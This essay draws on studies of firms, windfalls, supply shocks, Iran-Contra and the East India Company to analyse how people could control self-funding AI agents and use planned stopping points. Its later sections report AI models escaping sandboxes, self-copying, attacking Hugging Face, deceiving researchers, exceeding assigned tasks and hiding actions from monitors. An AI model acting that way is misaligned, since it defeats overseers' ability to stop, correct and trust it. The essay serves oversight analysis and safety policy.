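The oil evidence has weaknesses. Managers who expected prices to keep rising may have made an honest mistake, and Jensen blames some of the failed acquisitions on bad luck. Tax savings also explain part of the gain to shareholders when firms borrow more. Managers also do not always keep surplus cash. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* reports that mature firms that pay money out to shareholders make up most of the public stock market by value or earnings. Free cash flow lets managers ignore their investors,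 but investors have evidently found ways to stop many of them from doing so.

### Eleven windfalls

A rise in oil prices changes both how much money an oil company has and what it ought to do, so it's hard to tell which affected the managers' behaviour. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for firms that suddenly received a large sum without any improvement in their business. They began with 110 companies that had won or lost money in lawsuits reported by two newspapers between 1980 and 1986. They excluded cases whose verdict might affect the firm's prospects, for example by restraining a competitor, and awards that were small compared with the firm's income, which left eleven winners. Most of these firms' cases concerned old events or products they no longer made, and the median award, after legal fees and tax, was 22 per cent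 of the firm's assets.

Few of these firms had good uses for the money. The median firm's market value was only 52 per cent of the book value of its assets, which suggests that investors expected little from further investment. Managers who put shareholders first would have paid out most of the award. The table shows what happened over roughly the next three years.

| Use of the money | Median firm, as a share of the award | What shareholders would have wanted |
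|---|---|---|
| Buying other businesses | 101% | Little or nothing |
| Extra investment | 6% | Little or nothing |
| Extra dividends | 0% | A large increase |
| Buying back shares | 29%, about half of it additional to earlier buybacks | A large increase, open to all shareholders |
| Extra pay for the top three executives | 16% | Little or nothing |
| Additional long-term debt | 15% | No increase |

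The shares of the award add up to more than the whole because the median firm differs from row to row and because the firms borrowed more. Even the share buybacks often served the managers, who used them to remove large outside shareholders who might have challenged them. Some firms bought businesses far from their usual one. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years.

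Blanchard and colleagues calculated that after three years the median firm was worth $31 million less than if it had put its investment money into an account paying 10 per cent. That figure depends on how one treats the value of the original business, and on another of their three measures the median loss was only about $55,000. One firm, Jamesbury, built a factory for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award, as one would expect if a lack of cash had been holding back a good project. The authors acknowledge that eleven firms are too few for a definitive conclusion. Most of the firms were also doing badly before they won, so the study is better evidence about struggling firms than about successful ones.

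Three firms made no significant acquisitions after the award and, to the researchers' surprise, other companies took over all three within three years. A firm holding cash is an attractive target, so a manager who wants to stay independent has a reason to spend the money quickly, even on something useless. The threat of takeover, which Jensen hoped would discipline managers, may therefore have encouraged some of the waste.

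### Rich divisions and poor ones

A firm can also move money between its own divisions without asking an outside investor. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* examines 165 conglomerates, firms that owned businesses in several industries, in 1979. Divisions in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more than independent firms in the same industries, while divisions in industries with good prospects tended to invest less. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned few shares and so had less of their own money at stake. Only 53 of the 165 were still independent conglomerates in 1994. If investors were correcting the problem, they took up to fifteen years, though firms also disappear for other reasons.

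Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied parts of oil companies that had little to do with oil, such as chemical units, after the 1986 collapse in oil prices cut the companies' income. These units cut their investment sharply compared with the median for their industries, and the cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. This suggests that a parent with a large income supports weak divisions it would otherwise question, and that a fall in that income affects them within a year.

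An economist at the US Federal Reserve soon disputed this. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, pointed out that if a lack of cash forced the companies to cut investment, their cash flow must have fallen by more than their investment did. He checked this for all 26 companies in Lamont's sample:

- At six, cash flow rose. DuPont's went up by more than $750 million, yet it cut investment by $309 million.
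- One company, Litton, increased its investment although its cash flow fell.
- Seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow fell.
- Twelve cut investment by less than their cash flow fell, as Lamont's explanation requires.

Most of the companies were also rich. Their combined holdings of cash and liquid securities rose by more than a quarter in 1986, to $31.5 billion, and more than half the companies bought back shares. Schnure thought only two, Fina and Zapata, were really short of money, and that both had probably been short in 1985 as well.

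Schnure makes a strong case that most of these companies could have afforded to keep investing. But his test uses totals for each company, which include oil projects that the fall in prices had made unprofitable. It doesn't explain why the non-oil units cut back more than others in their industries. Perhaps managers spend freely when income is high and become careful when it falls, long before the money runs out. In that case a fall in income can change what an organisation does even if it has large reserves. Whoever caused the fall would struggle to predict the result, though, because the managers would still choose what to cut.

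### When a supplier stops delivering

Money is unusually easy to replace, since one investor's dollars are as good as another's, whereas a specialised part may have only one maker. In a 2016 study of natural disasters in the United States, the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat measured how this difference affects production. American companies have to report any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, so the researchers could link suppliers to their customers. They compared firms whose suppliers were hit by a hurricane, flood or other disaster with firms whose suppliers were not.

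When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, a large effect given that the supplier usually provided only a small share of what the customer bought. The damage was greatest when the supplier made something specialised, as one would expect if the customer could not quickly find a substitute. It also spread to the customer's other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit, because a factory that can't get one part has less use for the rest. A government that withheld a part from an AI system's hardware suppliers should expect similar losses among firms that have no connection with the system.

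Car manufacturers fared worse in 2021. They had cancelled orders for chips early in the pandemic because they expected to sell fewer cars. Demand recovered sooner than they expected, but by then chip factories had sold much of their capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, but cars couldn't leave the factory without them. In September 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the industry would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year.

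Some carmakers delayed or softened the effect of the chip shortage. After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, Toyota had asked suppliers to keep months' worth of important chips in stock. These stocks protected it well into 2021, but it too had to cut production sharply that September. General Motors sold some vehicles without features such as heated seats. Tesla rewrote software so that its cars could use chips that were easier to find, and its deliveries rose by almost 90 per cent over the year.

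The shortage shows that withholding a cheap part can stop an industry, and that stocks and substitutes determine how soon. It's weaker evidence about control, because nobody was using the chips to make Ford or Toyota do something. A supplier trying to do that would also have had to tell the carmaker what it wanted, resume deliveries if the carmaker complied, and refuse higher offers from other customers.

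### An organisation meant to pay for itself

In October 1984 the US Congress forbade intelligence agencies to spend money on the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff looked for money elsewhere. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, worked with Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman. Secord and Hakim ran companies and Swiss bank accounts that they called the Enterprise. North later testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, had wanted a "self-sustaining" organisation that could carry out secret operations whenever the government needed them.

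According to the congressional committees that investigated the affair in 1987, the Enterprise took in nearly $48 million. It had aircraft, an airstrip, a ship and secure communications equipment. Some of the money came from secretly selling American missiles to Iran for more than the Enterprise paid for them. These sales left a surplus of about $16 million, of which at least $3.8 million went to help the Contras.

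The Enterprise got round Congress's control of public money. When members of Congress asked about North's activities in 1985 and 1986, officials gave them false answers. But the Enterprise was still far from independent. Its most profitable business depended on missiles from American military stocks, which officials could have refused to release, and North continued to direct much of its work. Congress had lost control of the operation to a few members of the executive branch, who still directed the Enterprise.

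The operation came to light largely by accident. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the supply planes and captured a surviving crew member, Eugene Hasenfus, who told reporters about the flights. A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales to Iran on November 3. On November 25 the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the Contras, and the president dismissed North. Swiss authorities froze the bank accounts soon afterwards.

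Two years passed between the ban and the capture of Hasenfus, but officials ended the operation less than two months after it became public. Dismissal, frozen accounts and public hearings all worked even though Congress had no power over the Enterprise's income. The courts were slower and less successful. North was tried in 1989, and an appeals court later overturned his convictions.

### A company with its own taxes

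The English East India Company became independent on a much larger scale. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and for a century and a half its income came mainly from trade. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It could now use taxes to pay soldiers, and use the soldiers to win more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 200,000 men.

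Even the Company's directors in London struggled to control its officials in India. A letter took about six months to arrive by sea, so an official could start and finish a war before an order forbidding it reached him. Parliament faced an even longer delay because it had to work through the directors.

The Company's lack of money gave Parliament its first good opportunity to control it. Despite its new taxes, the Company was close to bankruptcy by 1772 and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and in return imposed rules on how it governed Bengal. In 1784 Parliament created a government board to supervise the Company. When the Company's charter was renewed in 1813, Parliament opened most trade with India to competitors, and at the next renewal, in 1833, it ended the Company's commercial business. The British state took over the government of India in 1858,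 after a major rebellion.

Parliament therefore took eight years after the grant of tax rights to impose serious regulation, and 93 years to end the Company's rule. The delay was disastrous for the people the Company ruled. Between one and ten million people died in the Bengal famine of 1769–70, depending on the estimate, while the Company went on collecting taxes.

British politicians had legal authority over the Company throughout, because its charter came from the state. They were slow to use that authority, partly because the government earned a large income from duties on the tea the Company imported and many members of Parliament owned Company shares. In Emerson's terms, the Company had come to depend less on Britain, while Britain's dependence on it had grown. A government that taxed very profitable AI agents might find it similarly hard to shut them down.

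### How far AI agents resemble firms

These organisations consisted of people, which made them easier to control than an AI agent might be. Courts could summon their managers and imprison them for lying. Staff could refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper, and owners could sell their shares or vote against the directors. The Enterprise lost its secrecy when soldiers captured a crewman who was willing to talk. If a thousand copies of an agent share the same weights and aims, an investigator may not find one that disagrees with the others.

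Firms also grow slowly. A company that opens a second office has to find a building and hire and train staff, whereas an agent in Palisade Research's experiments could copy itself in under an hour when it had a suitable target. A takeover that removes bad managers after three years may be quick enough for a conglomerate, but anything that slow would have been no use against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours. The methods that eventually worked on the oil companies and the East India Company are therefore poor evidence that people could stop a fast-moving AI system in time.

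The record may also make control look more reliable than it is. Historians know about the Enterprise because somebody exposed it. Any other secret organisations that funded themselves and were never discovered are missing from the evidence.

In other respects an AI agent is much weaker than a firm. Pennzoil received about $2.3 billion after fees and tax from its lawsuit against Texaco because a court could make Texaco pay. An agent can't sue a customer who cheats it or a cloud company that closes its account. It can use a human helper or a company as a front, but the helper may keep the money. Giving agents their own corporations, as Arbel and colleagues propose, would reduce this weakness but also reduce the agents' anonymity.

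No agent has anything like the East India Company's land, soldiers or tax revenue. The Company could defend its sources of income by force, while an agent's machines normally belong to somebody who can unplug them. Developers can also test a model thousands of times before they release it and retrain it if they dislike what it does, which shareholders have never been able to do with managers. However, developers can no longer retrain an agent once it runs on weights they can't reach.

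Jensen's argument depends on motives as well as money. He argues that managers waste free cash flow because growth brings them power and higher pay. If they wanted exactly what shareholders wanted, the extra cash would do no harm. Developers don't train AI agents to want promotion, and an agent might hand over its surplus every month as instructed. But an agent with almost any long-term goal may have instrumental reasons to keep the money. We can't tell from studies of American executives in the 1980s which kind of agent developers will build.

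The evidence about supplies applies to AI more directly than the evidence about money, because a machine that lacks a vital part stops working regardless of what its operator wants. But Tesla avoided some of the effects of the chip shortage by rewriting its software, and writing software is one of the things AI agents do best.

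## Planned stopping points and whether they are used

Congress had to find out about the Enterprise before ending it, and OpenAI had to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. People have to do less when an activity has an exit point, because it ends at a planned time unless somebody decides to continue it.

### What happens when nobody decides

Planned stopping points are common outside AI. A drug company pays for a small trial and checks the results before paying for a larger one. A department gets a budget that expires in December. A client hires a supplier for a year, and the contract ends unless the client renews it. Legislatures write sunset clauses, under which a law or agency lapses on a set date unless they renew it. In the United States, most federal advisory committees end after two years unless renewed.

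Some arrangements look like stopping points but continue by default. Many contracts renew themselves every year unless the client cancels, so a client who forgets keeps paying. Suppose a manager has to review an AI agent every month but does so properly only 60 per cent of the time. If the agent runs until she objects, a harmful one has a 40 per cent chance of getting through each review and about a 6 per cent chance of getting through three. If the agent stops unless she renews it, a harmful one stops at the first review even if she forgets.

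The drawback is that a useful agent also stops 40 per cent of the time. Texas reviews many of its state agencies about every twelve years, and an agency under review closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without passing the bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Nobody wanted to abolish medical licensing, but the governor had to call a special session to keep the board open. People who find such interruptions annoying may start signing renewals without reading them. The activity then continues until someone objects, even if the policy is to stop it by default.

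An agent with its own income can also get past some exit points. If a cloud rental ends when payment stops, it works as an exit point while a sponsor is paying, because the sponsor has to keep choosing to pay. But an agent that pays from its own wallet can renew the rental itself. For the rental to remain an exit point, renewal has to depend on something only a person can supply, such as a signed permission that expires every week, and the machine must not run the agent without it. The machine's owner can arrange this, but a developer can't impose it on other people's machines.

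### How much can happen between reviews

In the earlier copying example, a population of agents doubled every 35 days. If reviews take place every *T* days, and people need another *L* days to notice the growth and act on it, then a population that starts growing just after a review multiplies by

2^((*T* + *L*)/35)

before anyone stops it. The table shows the result for three intervals.

| Time between reviews | Growth by the next review | Growth with 14 more days to notice and act | Share of copies to remove to get back to the starting number |
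|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 52% | 34% |
| 30 days | 81% | 2.4 times the original number | 58% |
| 91 days | 6 times the original number | 8 times the original number | 88% |

The last column accounts for the 14-day delay. After a quarterly review, people would have to remove seven of every eight copies just to undo the growth since the previous review.

Reviewing more often stops helping much once the delay is longer than the interval between reviews. With a 14-day delay, moving from weekly to daily reviews reduces the growth from 52 to 35 per cent, while keeping weekly reviews and cutting the delay to one day reduces it to 17 per cent. No company would pay for an investigation as expensive as METR's every week, so frequent reviews have to be cheap, which usually means they're shallow.

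For systems as fast as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even a daily review could come too late. An alternative is to tie reviews to growth. If a population must stop and wait for permission each time it doubles, it can't more than double between reviews, however quickly it copies itself. OpenAI's original safety framework, published in 2023, used a similar rule for training, with tests at least every time effective computing power doubled. Such a rule needs a reliable count, though, and agents that hide their copies would make the count too low.

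### Whether people stop what they started

Reviews achieve little if the reviewers always vote to continue. The best-known evidence that they might is *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would receive $10 million, while the others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All of them then read five years of results, which in half the cases showed the chosen division recovering and the other declining, and in the other half showed the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

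Students who had picked a division and then seen it decline gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, since giving the division more money let the students keep believing they had been right the first time. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. The participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, which might matter if self-justification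 causes escalation.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed the original procedure more closely, with 400 online participants. People who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.41 million on average, and people who had inherited the choice gave it $6.99 million. Responsibility had a similar effect on successful divisions, which received $11.49 million from people who had chosen them and $9.02 million from people who hadn't. Both groups gave a failing division less than half the money and less than they gave a successful one, the opposite of what Staw found.

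Part of the gap may come from differing opinions of the investment rather than pride. Somebody who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it's the better business, whereas somebody who inherits that choice may have disagreed with it. Staw's design can't separate this explanation from pride. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes another explanation, from research on how people weigh gains and losses. If people think of the first investment as a loss, they may accept a risky second one for the chance of winning the money back. This would affect a new reviewer too if the report she reads begins with how much the project has already lost.

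Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists a further attempt from 2022 with a mixed outcome. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not. They also cite one in which past spending made people persist in hypothetical stories but had the reverse effect on the same people in a task that measured their behaviour. The evidence that people favour their own choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that failure makes them spend more.

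One precaution is to have someone who didn't launch a project decide whether to renew it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. Experimenters have also found that people give up a losing course more readily if they set a minimum target beforehand and agree to change policy if they miss it. For an AI agent, the operators could write down in January what it must achieve by March, then have someone who didn't launch it make the decision in March.

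### Weak drugs and full bank accounts

Participants in these experiments don't lose their jobs by closing a division, but managers of a small biotechnology company may have nothing left to manage if they drop its only promising drug. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied what such companies do at the points where a drug trial can end. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials test for signs that it works, and larger Phase III trials are meant to confirm that it works before the company seeks regulatory approval.

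In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared large, established firms with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. The smaller firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III. The difference was greater among small firms with large cash reserves.

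Established firms and one-drug firms passed through the same stages, so having an exit point evidently didn't ensure that managers used it. Guedj and Scharfstein blame a conflict between managers and shareholders. Managers of a one-drug firm have no other drug to move to if they stop, as managers of an established firm do. Cash makes it easier for them to carry on because, unlike founders who receive venture capital in instalments, they don't have to persuade investors to pay for the next trial.

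The study doesn't prove that the cash caused the persistence. Investors may have given more money to firms with unusually confident managers, who would have continued anyway. Shareholders in a company with one drug might also prefer a small chance of success to closing down. Still, the pattern fits what Jensen and Blanchard found about managers with surplus money, and it suggests asking what else any AI company would have to sell if it stopped at its planned stopping point.

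### Agencies, companies and two ways to end

Public agencies rarely compete for customers, so they can continue for a long time without anyone deciding that they should. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, a study of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923. He found that 148 of them, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. The book became a standard reference for the view that governments almost never close anything.

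David Lewis, another political scientist, found in 2002 that 62 per cent of the agencies the US government created after 1946 had ended by 1997. Much of the large difference from Kaufman's result comes from the method. Kaufman compared two years half a century apart, so he missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. He also started with agencies that had already survived until 1923, and most of his sample belonged to cabinet departments, which may have protected them. Lewis included agencies from the year they began, when many are vulnerable.

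Lewis also found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. An agency was in more danger when opponents of its creators came to power. Turnover accidentally had the same effect as the precaution from the escalation research, because the new officials hadn't chosen the agency and had no reason to defend the choice. But the agencies they closed weren't necessarily the useless ones, since an agency's political protection may not depend on how useful its work is.

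Companies disappear much faster than Kaufman's agencies. In 2015 Madeleine Daepp and colleagues published a study of more than 25,000 North American companies that were publicly traded between 1950 and 2009. About half the companies in any group stopped reporting sales within roughly ten years, and an old company was about as likely to disappear in the following year as a young one. At that rate about 3 per cent would remain after fifty years, compared with 85 per cent of the agencies.

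Many of these companies disappeared because they merged or were sold to another firm, which their owners had to agree to. Others ran out of money, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether the company was worth continuing. Its creditors only have to notice that it hasn't paid them. A tax-funded government agency seldom ends this way, which is one reason a legislature has to decide to close it.

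An unprofitable AI agent would stop when it could no longer pay its server bill, even if nobody had planned a stopping point or remembered the agent. Once an agent breaks even, somebody has to decide to end it. Breaking even is therefore a more serious change than the sums involved would suggest, because people's decisions have ended things much less reliably than bankruptcy has.

### Promises to stop

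AI developers wrote stopping points into their safety policies before they had much occasion to use them. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three developers' policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards weren't good enough for the risks. The policies also specified when to test a model, typically during training and before and after deployment, and allowed developers to revise them as they learned more.

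Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may do little except let a less careful rival get ahead, which is a reasonable argument for the change. But the new condition depends partly on how quickly other companies are progressing, while the old one depended on Anthropic's own safeguards, which it could inspect and improve. The new condition also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

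A pledge that the company can rewrite is weaker than it looks, but it still has some value because the rewriting is public and other people can criticise it. Similarly, a legislature can repeal its own sunset clause, but only by a vote.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge. In a post on August 31, 2026, it said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are collections of practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding.

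OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment it was running in. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. The company delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

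A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, so the pause began on about September 20. OpenAI gives the same date for the incident, so it stopped training almost immediately. After the June alert, it had taken more than three weeks to end the hacking test. The faster response is what one would expect if the new rules about pausing first and checking afterwards had worked, but a single case can't show that they caused it.

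Both pauses depended on somebody detecting a problem and people deciding to stop. Neither was an exit point in the strict sense, because no review date had arrived and no budget had expired.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October, is a better example of a planned stopping point, because companies normally decide before a launch whether a model is ready. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites *The New York Times* as reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model fell short of its safety standards. OpenAI described the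 problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026).

OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market, which counts in its favour. But it had less to lose than it might have, because, as Gangwar notes, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It was more like an established drug company with several products than a small one with a single candidate. A developer with one model and a few months of cash might have decided differently on the same test results.

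In all these cases, a company stopped work that it ran, funded and could end without asking anyone. The pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. They provide very little evidence about an agent that pays for its own servers elsewhere, because its developer's release decisions don't affect whether it keeps running. Other parties control the useful stopping points for such an agent, for instance a cloud company that requires customers to renew their identity checks every month.

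### Making developers argue for continuing

OpenAI has also proposed requiring a safety case before a training run may continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can be very serious have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deployment.

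Including training matters because a review before release comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. The summer's events showed that a model can attack somebody's network at that stage, even if it never becomes a product.

Requiring a safety case would also reverse the default that let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June. Under the proposal, a run would stop unless somebody could make a convincing argument for continuing. Because training changes the model, an argument that was sound in the first week might be wrong by the fourth, so the company would have to set an interval or a trigger for writing a new safety case.

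The main weakness is that the company would be judging its own argument. The people who know a training run best would probably write the case, and they are usually the ones who want the run to continue. Feakins and colleagues call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent", so developers don't yet have the settled practice that an aircraft maker can rely on. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the case would help, provided the company couldn't choose a more agreeable one.

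### What has happened since October

OpenAI disclosed on October 23 that it had resumed training its most advanced models three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had first tightened its security, blocked internet access, and told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement that ANI quotes, OpenAI says that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they weren't supposed to reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

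One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without realising it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so people were still using the old one. Finding such flaws is a good use of a pause, but it also means the agents could have found them first during an ordinary training run.

OpenAI says it did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards,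 but that the groups had not verified this.

The company therefore decided when to stop, what it had to fix and whether it had fixed it. Outsiders learned of the restart 22 days after it happened, too late to object. The 11 days of intensive testing may well have been enough, but a stopping point protects other people better when they can see the conditions for restarting before the restart.

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 and, as Bloomberg notes, only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI says the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely, but this doesn't show that the model stays within its authorisation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Each move between these stages is a natural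 point to hold a model until somebody approves it.

The new model may also make such reviews harder to time. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch, describes it as OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. If such models doubled the pace of research, each of a company's quarterly reviews would have to cover as much change as six months used to bring.
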